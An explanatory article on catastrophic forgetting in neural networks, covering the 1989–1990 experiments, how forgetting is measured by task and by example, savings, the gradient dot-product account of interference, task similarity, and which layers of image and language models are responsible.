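# Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks: the main findings, and how forgetting is measured by task and by example

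## What is catastrophic forgetting?

Catastrophic forgetting is the large, rapid loss of earlier learning that occurs when a neural network is trained on new data. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989, and Roger Ratcliff followed in 1990. McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" because their network forgot far more than people do in similar circumstances. Researchers also use their original term, catastrophic interference.

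Catastrophic forgetting makes neural networks expensive to update. Developers usually train a network, freeze it and release it. When a substantial amount of new data becomes available later, they most often discard the network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*). For a large language model, this may cost millions of dollars each time. Fine-tuning, which means training the existing network a little further on a smaller, more specific body of data, is much cheaper but can damage abilities the network already had. Research on networks that could keep learning without such damage is called continual learning.

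### How a network learns

Much of the research on forgetting uses networks that read handwritten digits. The input is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, and the output is ten probabilities, one for each digit. Layers of simple units connect the input to the output. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes on a result. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) uses a digit network with two layers of 400 units between input and output, and about 478,000 weights. Every image passes through the same weights, and none are reserved for a particular digit, so an adjustment that helps with 7s can also change the answer to a 3.

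The weights start out random, and training adjusts them using training examples, which are images paired with their right answers. The adjustment needs a measure of error, the loss. For the digit network, the loss on one image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right digit. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Calculus then yields, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. The full list of these slopes is the gradient, and a gradient step moves all the weights a little way downhill. In its plainest form:

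new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight

The learning rate sets how far the weights move in one step. Each step uses a small batch of examples, in this case 128 images. An epoch is one complete pass through the training data. The loss covers only the examples in the batch, so if the batches contain no 3s, it doesn't measure how a step changes the network's answers on 3s.

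Accuracy is the share of examples that the network classifies correctly. Researchers measure it on separate test examples, because a network can do well on its training examples by memorising them. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Accuracy is coarser than the loss. If the probability the network assigns to the right digit falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the loss rises, but the answer is still right, so accuracy does not change.

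### The basic experiment

An experiment on forgetting needs at least two tasks. A task is a set of data that the researcher trains on or tests as one unit. Suppose task A is to tell 0s from 1s and task B is to tell 2s from 3s. The researcher trains a network on A and measures its accuracy on test examples from A, then continues training it on B without any examples from A. The researcher then tests the network on A again. Forgetting is the drop in accuracy between the two tests.

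The experiment also needs a control, an identical network trained on A and B mixed together, to test whether the network is simply too small to hold both tasks. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) points out that the same network can learn both tasks when their examples are interleaved, so the forgetting is due to the order of the data rather than a lack of room.

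Language models show the same effect. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with two million weights on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing their digits, sorting their digits, and adding modulo 1000 (keeping only the last three digits of the sum). As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

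Limited capacity can still matter when a network is nearly saturated. Marek and colleagues also trained a model with six million weights on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), a very large amount of text for its size, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. They added a penalty for drifting away from its earlier predictions. The same penalty had let a less heavily trained model improve its Spanish without losing English, but the saturated model got better at one language only by getting worse at the other. The argument from the mixed control therefore holds only where the control succeeds, as it does in the digit experiments.

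### Stability and plasticity

A network that keeps learning needs plasticity, the capacity to change in response to new data, and stability, the capacity to retain what it has already learned. The tension between the two is called the stability-plasticity dilemma. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) places catastrophic forgetting at one end of a continuum, where the network is too plastic, and entrenchment at the other, where early learning has fixed the weights so firmly that the network learns little from later material. An average score does not distinguish the two ends. A network that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one with the reverse scores, an example from van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi. It is still debatable how strict the dilemma is. Marek and colleagues argue that a network with spare capacity can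 learn without forgetting if the loss also covers the old data, but most of their evidence comes from models with at most 46 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

Forgetting, which lowers scores on old tasks, is also distinct from loss of plasticity, a gradual decline in the ability to learn new ones. Dohare and colleagues trained image networks on thousands of two-way classification tasks in sequence and tested them on each task right after they had trained on it. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did little or no better than a simple linear network.

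### Three settings for the same digits

How much a network appears to forget depends heavily on what information it receives at test time. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias use this to divide continual learning into three settings. The same example can illustrate all three: a network learns the ten digits in five successive pairs, starting with 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and ending with 8 and 9.

In task-incremental learning, the network receives each test image along with the identity of its pair, so when it sees a 3, it only has to choose between 2 and 3. In domain-incremental learning, it receives only the image and must decide whether the digit is the first or second of its pair. Because the pairs are in numerical order, this amounts to deciding whether the digit is even or odd, which the network can do without identifying the pair. In class-incremental learning, the network also receives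 only the image, but it must decide which of the ten digits the image shows, so it has to identify both the pair and the digit within it.

The 2022 comparison covered all three versions, with the digits divided into pairs at random and each experiment repeated 20 times. The control network trained on all the digits mixed together for the same total of 10,000 gradient steps. The percentages are test accuracies at the end of training, averaged over the five pairs.

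| Setting | Supplied at test time | Question | Pairs in sequence | All pairs mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Image and its pair | Which of these two digits? | 84.3% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | Image only | First or second of its pair? | 60.1% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | Image only | Which of the ten digits? | 19.9% | 98.2% |

Guessing would score 50% in the first two settings and 10% in the third, so the raw percentages are not directly comparable. The domain-incremental figure is close to the score of a network that always got the last pair right and guessed on the other four. The class-incremental figure is almost exactly the score of a network that got the last two digits right and the other eight wrong. We can't confirm either explanation from the averages alone, because other mixtures of right and wrong answers would produce the same averages.

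The loss of old skills is only part of the reason the class-incremental score is so low. A network that still separated 0 from 1 perfectly, and had since learned to separate 2 from 3, would never have had to tell a 1 from a 2, because the two digits never appeared together in training. Two protective methods common in experiments on forgetting illustrate this. Replay mixes examples of earlier tasks, either stored or generated by a model, into the training for the new one. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss for moving weights away from their old values. The penalty is largest for the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks.

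When the network was told which pair each digit came from, both methods kept accuracy at about 99%. In the class-incremental setting, replay with 100 stored images per digit reached 88.8%, while elastic weight consolidation reached 20.6%, barely better than no protection. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias suggest that replay has the advantage because, unlike a penalty on changing the weights, it puts digits from different pairs side by side during training.

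In the task-incremental setting, the network always receives the pair, so a researcher could build five small networks, one for each pair, and pick the right one every time. This arrangement would forget nothing, and it scored 99.6% in the same comparison. A method that only prevents forgetting in this setting has therefore achieved little. The harder aim is to share what the network learns across tasks, so that one task helps with another.

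### Two uses of the word "forgetting"

All the experiments so far concern interference between tasks, where the data change and performance on the earlier data falls. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) also applies the word "forgetting" to individual training examples, which a network can forget even when the data don't change. Toneva and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, on one fixed collection of images in random order, and recorded whether it classified each image correctly whenever that image came up in a batch. A forgetting event occurs when an image that was classified correctly at one check is misclassified at the next.

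The idea of counting forgetting events came from catastrophic forgetting. Each batch can be seen as something like a miniature task, and a gradient step that suits the 128 images in one batch may make the network misclassify an image it got right earlier. The conditions are much milder, though, because in an ordinary run that image returns in the next epoch and the network can relearn it, whereas in the basic experiment task A's examples never return. A network can have a great many forgetting events and still finish with excellent accuracy. The count describes how firmly the network held a particular example during training, not how much ability a later round of training destroyed.

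*A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the word "forgetting" even more broadly, to include forgetting that developers want, such as machine unlearning. Machine unlearning means deliberately removing the influence of particular training data, for instance after a person asks for their data to be deleted. Catastrophic forgetting, by contrast, is an unwanted side effect of learning something else.

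### An unchanged average

Tracking individual examples is also useful when the data change. A researcher can give a model the same test questions before and after further training and compare the answers one by one. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that this matters especially for factual knowledge, because learning one fact, such as the name of a US president, does not make up for forgetting another.

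Suppose a model takes the same four-question test before and after an update. It gets only the first and second questions right before the update, and only the second and third right afterwards. Its average accuracy is 50% both times, even though it now gets the first question wrong.

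## What did the first experiments find?

Neural network researchers in the 1980s already knew that new learning disturbs old learning, but McCloskey and Cohen complained that their colleagues described the disturbance "as if it were mild and/or readily avoided" (quoted in French, 1999, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*). Many psychologists were then proposing neural networks, which they called connectionist, as models of human memory. McCloskey and Cohen therefore used simple sums to test how much a network forgets, and lists of paired words to test whether it forgets as people do.

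### Ones and twos

Hetherington and Seidenberg, who rebuilt the addition network the same year, report in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (1989) that it had 28 input units, 50 units in the middle and 24 output units. Each of the two digits being added had twelve input units, and the other four indicated the operation. Each digit switched on three neighbouring units: the first three for 0, the second to fourth for 1, and so on up to 9. Consecutive digits therefore shared two of their three units, which made 1+5 and 2+5 very similar inputs. The output used the same code, with twelve units for the tens digit of the answer and twelve for the last digit.

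McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on the "ones", the 17 sums of single digits that contain a 1, until every output unit was within 0.1 of its target. This took about 35 passes through the set. Then they trained it only on the 17 "twos". Hetherington and Seidenberg report that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos, and to 30% after two. French reports that it fell to 20% within the first five passes, 1% after another five, and zero by the fifteenth. One correct sum out of 17 would be about 6%, so the 1% figure must be an average over several tests.

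The score of zero is slightly puzzling because, as French describes the two sets, both contain 1+2 and 2+1, which a network that had mastered the twos should have answered correctly. Either the score left those sums out or the network had not yet learned them. Hetherington and Seidenberg removed the overlap, leaving 16 sums in each set, and averaged their results over five runs. The number of correct answers on the ones fell from 16 to 8.6 (54%) after one pass through the twos, and to 2.8 (18%) after five passes. These percentages are close to the original figures, so the finding doesn't depend on the shared sums.

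When McCloskey and Cohen mixed all the sums of the digits 1 to 9 in random order, the same network learned every one, so it was large enough for the task.

They also tried to get rid of the effect. The Wikipedia article *Catastrophic interference* lists the changes they made:

- using a different number of units in the middle layer
- changing the learning rate
- training for longer on the first material
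- freezing some of the weights
- setting the output targets to 0 and 1 instead of 0.1 and 0.9

None of these reduced the forgetting to a satisfactory level. Hetherington and Seidenberg tested the first and got much the same results with 13, 25 and 50 middle units. They had doubts about the learning rate of 0.25, which McCloskey and Cohen regarded as conservative. A rule of thumb in a standard handbook of the time would have given 0.036, about a seventh as much.

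### Two lists of words

The human comparison came from an experiment published in 1959 by the psychologists Barnes and Underwood. Their subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned a new adjective for each syllable. Learning the second list gradually interfered with memory of the first. But even when people had learned the second list about as well as they ever would, they could still recall more than half of the first.

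McCloskey and Cohen gave a network an equivalent pair of lists. One part of the input represented the syllable and another the list, so the input always indicated which of the two answers was correct. The network forgot nearly all of the first list before it got a single item on the second list right. The first gradient steps had moved its outputs away from the old answers but not yet far enough to produce the new ones, so the network had not simply replaced old correct answers with new ones.

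It is hard to say how many gradient steps should count as one human study trial, but we can largely avoid this problem by comparing people and the network when they have learned the second list equally well. At that point, people retain much of the first list and the network almost none. The difference in prior experience is harder to remove, because Barnes and Underwood's subjects had been using language for most of their lives, whereas the network started from random weights.

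### Old items and new ones

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, studied a different kind of memory, the ability to recognise whether an item has appeared before. Ratcliff used encoder networks, which must reproduce their input after passing it through a middle layer, usually a smaller one. A well-trained network reproduces familiar patterns more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so the match between input and output can be used to measure familiarity.

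In a typical memory experiment, people see a list once, item by item, and then take a test. Ratcliff trained the networks in the same order, and they rapidly forgot even items they had learned well. According to the Wikipedia article, this happened in both small and large networks, and one trial with new material was enough to cause a significant loss. In the larger networks, items learned in groups survived better than items learned singly, though the losses were still large. Some outputs blended an old pattern with a new one.

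The second problem was that more learning did not reliably make old items easier to tell from new ones. In some of Ratcliff's simulations, discrimination fell as learning went on, and in others it rose and then fell. People generally get better at telling old items from new ones with more study time. Testing only old items would not reveal this fault. A network that had learned to copy any pattern would reproduce every old item perfectly, but it would have no recognition memory because it would copy new items just as well. Ratcliff tried several variants of the network, including one with material learned beforehand, and none solved the two problems.

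How much such a network forgets depends on details of its construction. Kortge (1990), in *Episodic Memory in Connectionist Networks*, ran a similar experiment with an encoder network that had 32 inputs, 16 middle units and 32 outputs. Kortge trained it on 15 random patterns, one at a time, with up to 1,000 gradient steps on each. With the ordinary learning rule, the network forgot much less than the one in Ratcliff's first experiment, which was trained on only eight items.

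Kortge suggested two reasons. First, Ratcliff's units had activations between 0 and 1 rather than centred on zero, which makes different patterns more alike inside the network. Second, Ratcliff's starting weights were smaller. Larger starting weights push units towards the extremes of their range, where a later gradient step changes them less.

Making the network bigger also helped, but only when the patterns were unrelated. Kortge then made every pattern a distorted copy of a single original, flipping each element with a probability of one in four. On these similar patterns, a network four times as wide forgot, if anything, more steeply. This casts doubt on the idea that size alone will cure forgetting, since most of the things people learn resemble one another.

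### When is an answer lost?

All these results depend on a rule for deciding when the network has forgotten something. French calls the rule used in both early studies "exact recognition". The researcher presents an old input, and the item counts as remembered if every output unit is within 0.5 of its target, and as forgotten otherwise.

Hetherington and Seidenberg describe the addition study differently. They write that McCloskey and Cohen used a "best match" rule, which compares the output with the patterns for all possible answers and accepts the one with the smallest sum of squared differences across the output units.

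The two rules can score the same output differently. For example, the answer to 1+3 is written as 04, and its last digit switches on the fifth, sixth and seventh units. Suppose that after training on the twos, the fifth unit gives 0.3 when its target is 0.9, and every other unit is exactly on target. Exact recognition counts the sum as forgotten, because the fifth unit is 0.6 from its target. Best match counts it as remembered, because the squared error is 0.36 for the answer 4 and 0.68 for 5, the next closest answer.

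Best match is thus the more lenient rule in this example, but Hetherington and Seidenberg still found the collapse when they used it in their replication. The collapse also appeared in the raw error, which doesn't depend on a cut-off. The average squared error on the ones rose from 0.038 to 0.734 after one pass through the twos, and to 1.41 after five. The choice of cut-off therefore affects the exact percentages but did not cause the collapse.

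Both rules apply to one item at a time, so these researchers were already judging single examples in 1989, even though they published percentages. The percentage loses less information than usual in the addition study because the network began with every sum right. No newly correct sum could offset a loss, so the fall from 100% to 57% means that 43% of the answers were lost. The percentage still does not show which sums were lost, or whether a sum that was wrong after one pass was right again after the next.

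### Savings

A wrong answer also doesn't show how much the network has retained. In 1885, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus addressed the same problem in human memory by measuring relearning. Someone who can't recall a list may still relearn it faster than they would learn a new one, and the time saved is evidence that they retained some of it. Hetherington and Seidenberg applied this measure, called savings, to neural networks.

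The addition network was trained on the ones for 40 passes and then on the twos for another 40, after which its accuracy on the ones was only 12.5%. It was then trained on the ones mixed with a control set, the "threes", which were sums it had never been trained on. If training on the twos had wiped out the ones completely, the network should have learned the ones and the threes at the same speed.

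The network learned the ones faster than the threes, making significantly fewer errors on them over the first 25 passes of retraining, in results from ten runs. A network trained on both sets from the start showed no significant difference between them, so the ones were not simply easier. The first network's weights still held useful information about the ones, although its answers had been mostly wrong.

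Hetherington and Seidenberg also stress how quickly the network relearned the ones, with 86.3% correct after three passes of retraining and 97.5% after five. But they report that it did about equally well on the ones and the threes during those five passes, so much of the early speed must have come from something that helped with both sets, such as the network's practice at adding. The evidence for savings in particular is the gap that later opened up between the two sets.

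A second demonstration used a larger network that learned to pronounce 2,897 one-syllable English words. After the network had learned "tint", Hetherington and Seidenberg trained it 20 times on "pint", which has the same spelling pattern but a different vowel sound. The error on "tint" rose, but two more trials on "tint" brought the error below where it had been before the "pint" training.

These results showed that researchers could not judge from a low score alone how much a network had forgotten. A network might give no correct answers and still need only a few more training passes to give them all. French reports that later work also found catastrophic forgetting that was not "shallow" in this way, and that by 1999 most discussions used both exact recognition and savings to measure forgetting.

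French's own example of forgetting without savings comes from rats. In these experiments a rat learns to press a lever for food that arrives after a fixed delay, and the moment when it presses fastest shows when it expects the food. Rats learned a delay of 40 seconds, then one of 8 seconds, and then went back to 40. The return to 40 seconds was no faster than the earlier change to 8, as if they had never learned the longer delay. Rats that had first learned both delays together could later switch between them rapidly. French takes this to mean that new learning may have erased the old in the first group, much as it does in a network. If so, catastrophic forgetting is not peculiar to artificial networks, although the absence of savings in one task is slender evidence for complete erasure. (Modern researchers have added other ways of looking for knowledge that a network no longer displays.)

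### Practice and prior knowledge

Hetherington and Seidenberg objected mainly to the training schedule, in which the network learned sums in separate blocks. McCloskey and Cohen had chosen it because children don't learn all of arithmetic at once, but schoolbooks introduce new sums alongside old ones. If some memory of the old sums survives, a little practice should be enough to restore them.

To test this, Hetherington and Seidenberg trained the network in five overlapping stages of ten passes each. The first stage contained only ones. Later stages added the twos, threes, fours and fives in turn, while the ones became a smaller part of the mixture and were absent from the last stage. Performance on the ones dipped briefly when each new set was introduced, then recovered. Training then continued without any ones for a total of 35 passes, or 2,730 trials on other sums. At the end, the network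 still answered an average of 11.8 of the 13 ones correctly (91%). In the strictly blocked version, it had forgotten most of the ones after five passes.

Part of this may be generalization rather than memory. A network that has practised sums with five different digits may have learned enough about addition to work out 1+6 without retaining it as a separate fact. The experiment had no control network that learned the later sets but never saw the ones, so we can't separate the two explanations. Hetherington and Seidenberg accepted that training in strict blocks causes massive interference, but they doubted that small demonstrations, including their own, could establish general limits on neural networks.

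In their 1993 reply, McRae and Hetherington addressed the other oddity of the early experiments, that the network started out knowing nothing. They first trained a network on a large random sample of items from one domain, then taught it more items from that domain in sequence. *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, French's report on a 1993 workshop, describes Hetherington presenting the result that interference almost disappeared when the network had relevant prior knowledge. The explanation was that the earlier training had given the network a suitable way to represent such items, so the representations of new items overlapped less.

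The result applies to domains with a good deal of internal regularity. According to French's 1999 review, a large random sample from such a domain is enough to teach the network the regularities, so later items resemble what it already knows and require little change. English spelling is regular in this sense, despite words like "pint". The pairing of "dax" with "regal" is arbitrary, so practice with other syllables would not help anyone guess it. This may also be why material learned beforehand did not prevent forgetting in Ratcliff's networks.

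According to the workshop report, Hetherington measured forgetting by savings. A network can score well on that measure even if it gets many answers wrong before relearning them, so "virtually eliminated" is a weaker claim than it would be under exact recognition.

McRae and Hetherington's result therefore limits McCloskey and Cohen's finding but doesn't refute it. The original finding came from networks with random starting weights, trained on small sets in strict blocks. Networks today usually begin with a lot of prior training, and *Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* reports that large pretrained networks are much more resistant to forgetting than networks trained from scratch.

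## Why does learning something new change old answers?

A gradient step on a new example changes weights that the network also uses to answer old examples. Some old answers barely change, while others become wrong. For a small step, a short calculation gives the effect on each old example.

### One gradient step

The step moves every weight by minus the learning rate times its slope on the new example. To find the effect on an old example, we multiply each weight's movement by the slope of the old example's loss for that weight, and add up the results:

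change in old loss ≈ − learning rate × (old gradient · new gradient)

The dot means the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the products. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) gives the same derivation and notes that "old" and "new" can also refer to whole tasks.

A training step on a new example can raise the loss on one old example and lower it on another. Suppose a network has two weights, the learning rate is 0.1, and the gradient on the new example is (−1, 1). An old example with gradient (2, −1) has a dot product of −3 with the new gradient, so the step raises its loss by about 0.3. Another old example, with gradient (0.1, 0.2), has a dot product of 0.1, so the same step lowers its loss by about 0.01.

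In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) call it transfer when a training step on one example helps another, and interference when it harms another. Both effects are symmetrical, so if a step on example A harms example B, a step on B also harms A. If two examples depend on entirely separate weights, their gradients have a dot product of zero, and a step on one neither helps nor harms the other.

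The size of the effect depends on the lengths of the two gradients and the angle between them. The loss on an old example rises most when it is very sensitive to the weights that change and those weights move in the direction that increases it. Whether the network's answer becomes wrong also depends on how probable the right answer was before the update.

### A case small enough to work by hand

Our example is a network with no middle layer, which multiplies two input numbers by two weights and adds the results. Its weights are (1, 0), and it answers two old examples, x1 and x3, exactly right. We then train it only on a new example, x2, until it gets that right.

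| Example | Input | Target | Output before | Output after | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 (old) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| x3 (old) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| x2 (new) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Many pairs of weights would give the right answer for x2. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that gradient descent on the squared error ends at the solution closest to where it started. The smallest change that works is a multiple of x2. The output for x2 is 0.8 too high and x2 has length 1, so the new weights are (1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48).

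Training on x2 changes each old output by −0.8 times the dot product of the old input with x2. This dot product is 0.8 for x1 and 0.6 for x3, so the errors are 0.64 and 0.48. Under the 0.5 cut-off used in the early experiments, x1 counts as forgotten and x3 as remembered, although the training made both outputs less accurate.

The first-order formula does not capture the start of this process. The network makes no error on x1 at first, so the gradient there is zero and the formula gives no change. But because the output is exactly on target, moving it in either direction makes it worse. The first small step therefore creates an error on x1, and from then on the two gradients conflict.

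Learning a new example doesn't change the old outputs if the new input doesn't overlap with the old ones. Suppose the inputs have a third number, which is zero in both old examples. Training on (0, 0, 1) then changes only the third weight, whatever the target, so the old outputs stay the same. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) applies this principle to each layer of a larger network by keeping weight changes at right angles to the layer's old inputs.

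Learning a new example also does no harm if the old weights already produce its target. If the target for x2 had been 0.8, the network would have had nothing to correct. With a target of 0.7, the errors would have been only 0.08 on x1 and 0.06 on x3.

No pair of weights could have fitted all three examples, but forgetting also occurs when a network can fit the old and new examples together, as in the digit experiments. Suppose x2 is (0.8, 0.6, 1), still with a target of 0, and the network starts from weights (1, 0, 0). The weights (1, 0, −0.8) would answer all three examples correctly, but training on x2 alone leads to (0.68, −0.24, −0.4), with errors of 0.32 on x1 and 0.24 on x3. The loss on x2 is zero at both solutions, so it does not favour the one that preserves the old answers.

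### Overlapping representations

In a network with a middle layer, the slope for each weight in the last layer is the output error multiplied by the activation of the middle unit, which takes the place of the input. The last layer therefore contributes to the dot product the overlap between the two examples' output errors times the overlap between their middle-layer activations. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, derive this product for language models, along with a second term for the earlier layers.

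French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, attributed forgetting directly to overlap between activation patterns in the middle layer. French's measure takes the smaller of the two activations at each unit and averages over the units. The patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2) have an overlap of 0.3, while (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) have an overlap of 0. French's 1993 workshop report adds that forgetting is worst when high overlap coincides with a large output error, as we would expect from their product.

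To reduce the overlap, French devised activation sharpening. Each time the network is shown an example, the algorithm picks the most active middle units, moves their activations a fifth of the way towards 1 and reduces the others by a fifth. It then adjusts the incoming weights so that the network tends to produce the sharper pattern by itself.

French tested this on a network with eight middle units, which learned eleven associations and then one more. On the first test of an old association, the largest output error was almost always above 0.95. The ordinary network needed an average of 330 training cycles to relearn the association. Sharpening one unit reduced this to 81 cycles, and sharpening two reduced it to 53. With three units it rose to 175, and with four the benefit almost disappeared. The overlap between patterns changed in roughly the same way.

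French expected that reducing overlap would make a network generalize less well, since overlap also lets it apply old learning to new cases. A look-up table has no overlap and forgets nothing, but it can't answer anything outside the table. The 1991 experiments did not measure this effect. Stephan Lewandowsky, a psychologist who spoke at the 1993 workshop, concluded from several simulations that sharpening did not harm generalization.

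French (1994), in *Dynamically constraining connectionist networks to produce distributed, orthogonal representations*, replied that Lewandowsky's evidence was about the overall level of output activity, which can stay the same while the pattern loses detail. In one small constructed network with three all-or-nothing middle-layer patterns, two of the five output units stopped responding to the input.

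In a larger test, sharpening could fail to prevent forgetting. French trained a network to identify the party of 50 members of the US Congress from their votes, then taught it ten invented "mavericks" who voted with one party on six key issues but belonged to the other. The sharpened networks mostly took longer than the ordinary one to relearn the original members. Their average overlap was low only because most units were inactive for everyone, and the few active units were active for members of both parties. Low average overlap is therefore not a reliable sign that old answers are safe. Another method, which pushed the patterns apart while keeping many units active, cut relearning time by more than half.

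In language models, the middle-layer overlap between examples is usually positive, so the output errors often determine whether new training helps or harms old answers. Ren and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. In a "collision", a few training tokens produce very large errors, typically where the model had given a different token a high probability. In "erosion", many weak conflicts add up.

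Their example of erosion is a model that should answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems repeatedly rewards openings such as "To solve this", and each repetition makes a bare letter slightly less likely. Ignoring the training tokens with the largest errors protected the model's general abilities, but did little to prevent the fall in the total probability it gave to the four letters. Using a different response format for the mathematics preserved most of the multiple-choice behaviour. Accuracy could stay the same despite erosion, because the right letter can remain the most probable of the four.

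### How similar must two tasks be?

Overlap between tasks causes forgetting only if the network makes errors on the new task, so the most similar tasks do not necessarily interfere most. Evron and colleagues show this for a linear network trained on tasks that a single set of weights could answer perfectly.

In the simplest version, each task has one example, the two inputs have length 1 and are separated by an angle θ, the weights start at zero, and some weight vector of length at most 1 fits both examples. Once the network has fitted the old example, its error on the new one is at most sin θ. Correcting that error changes the old output by the error times the overlap between the inputs, which is cos θ. The largest possible error on the old example is therefore sin θ × cos θ. This is zero at 0°, where the tasks are identical, and at 90°, where they don't overlap. It peaks at 0.5, at 45°.

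Repetition changes which angle between the two tasks causes the most forgetting. If the network alternates between the tasks, forgetting shrinks, but most slowly when the tasks are nearly aligned. By Evron and colleagues' formula, that angle is about 13° after ten rounds. An earlier analysis by Doan and colleagues had concluded that more similar tasks carry a greater risk of forgetting. Evron and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a looser upper bound in that analysis.

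The assumption of a shared solution is important because it rules out contradictory examples. If the new example were x1 with a target of 0 instead of 1, learning it would completely erase the old answer.

Image networks show a similar pattern. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) began with two results that seemed to conflict. A network trained to distinguish two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, forgot less when the next task was also about objects than when it was about animals. But when the original task included two animals and two objects, a new task about objects made the network forget the old object classes more than the animals.

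Ramasesh and colleagues argue that similarity depends both on the pictures and on what the network has learned to distinguish. The two-object network had never needed to separate animals from objects, so it represented them in much the same way, which made the animal task moderately similar to the old one. The four-class network had learned to separate them. To test this explanation, the researchers first trained a network on two classes plus an "other" category of assorted images, which encouraged it to represent unfamiliar pictures differently. They then blended the images and labels of the old task with those of a new one in varying proportions, and trained the network on the result. Forgetting was greatest at intermediate blends.

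Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, controlled the similarity between tasks exactly by using a separate "teacher" network to generate the answers for each task. A "student" network learned from one teacher and then from another. Each teacher had one middle unit and the student had two, enough for both tasks. The student kept separate output weights for each task, so only changes to the weights in its earlier layer could cause forgetting. Again, forgetting was worst when the teachers' weights were moderately similar. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student can assign one unit to each teacher when the teachers are unrelated, but that they are harder to separate when they partly resemble each other.

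Their further simulations, with much wider networks, show why "similar" needs a more careful definition. Two tasks can need the same features but combine them differently, as in sorting digits into odd and even and then into low and high. They can also need different features but the same final step, as in counting blue squares and then red circles. Peak forgetting was lowest for tasks with unrelated features and identical final steps, whereas forgetting at the end of training was lowest for identical tasks. Whether intermediate similarity causes the most forgetting therefore depends on how similarity is defined and when in training forgetting is measured.

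### Where in the network does forgetting occur?

Ramasesh and colleagues also looked for the layers responsible for forgetting. They trained three types of image network on five classes of small photographs and then on five others. After the second task, activations had changed little in the layers near the input and a great deal in those near the output. Freezing the layers nearest the input during the second task barely affected how well the networks learned it.

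The most direct evidence came from resetting layers after training. When Ramasesh and colleagues returned the highest layers, except the final task-specific one, to their earlier weights, accuracy on the old task rose substantially. Resetting the same number of low layers raised it much less.

In language models, Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trace much of the forgetting to the output embeddings. Each token in the vocabulary has one, a list of weights the model uses to score how likely that token is to come next. They trained models of up to 1.4 billion weights on 40 million tokens, mostly of Korean text, and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English and code. They then repeated the training, freezing one group of weights at a time. If freezing a group reduces forgetting, changes in that group must have contributed to it.

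Freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients removed 31.3% to 51.0% of the forgetting in five models, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing the same number of weights in the body of the network, between the input and output embeddings, removed only 0.4% to 12.3%. A sixth model, the smallest, collapsed at its usual learning rate, and freezing helped only after Han and colleagues lowered the rate.

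Weights with tiny gradients can do so much damage because these models were trained with Adam, a common method that rescales the step for each weight. The dot-product formula gives these weights very little influence because it assumes plain gradient steps. Whenever the right token is a Korean one, the loss slightly pushes down the score of every other token, so an English word that never appears in the new text is only pushed down. Adam divides a weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size plus a small constant, ε, so a tiny but consistent gradient produces a nearly full-sized step.

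For example, with a steady gradient of 0.0000001 and the usual ε of 0.00000001, the weight moves at about 91% of the full rate. If ε is raised to 0.0001, it moves at about 0.1% of the full rate. Han and colleagues raised ε only for the output embeddings. This removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven models, the largest with 12 billion weights, without clearly impairing learning.

Where forgetting arises in the network depends on the new data. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on English instructions, which introduced little new vocabulary, freezing the output embeddings removed less than 3% of the forgetting. Freezing the feed-forward layers, which make up much of the network's body, removed 28% in one model and 40% in the other, but also reduced learning somewhat. Even with Korean instructions, freezing the attention layers, which combine information from different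 tokens, removed 42.7% of the forgetting in one model. Han and colleagues leave open whether attention makes a separate contribution, since the shares for different parts of the network don't add up to a whole.

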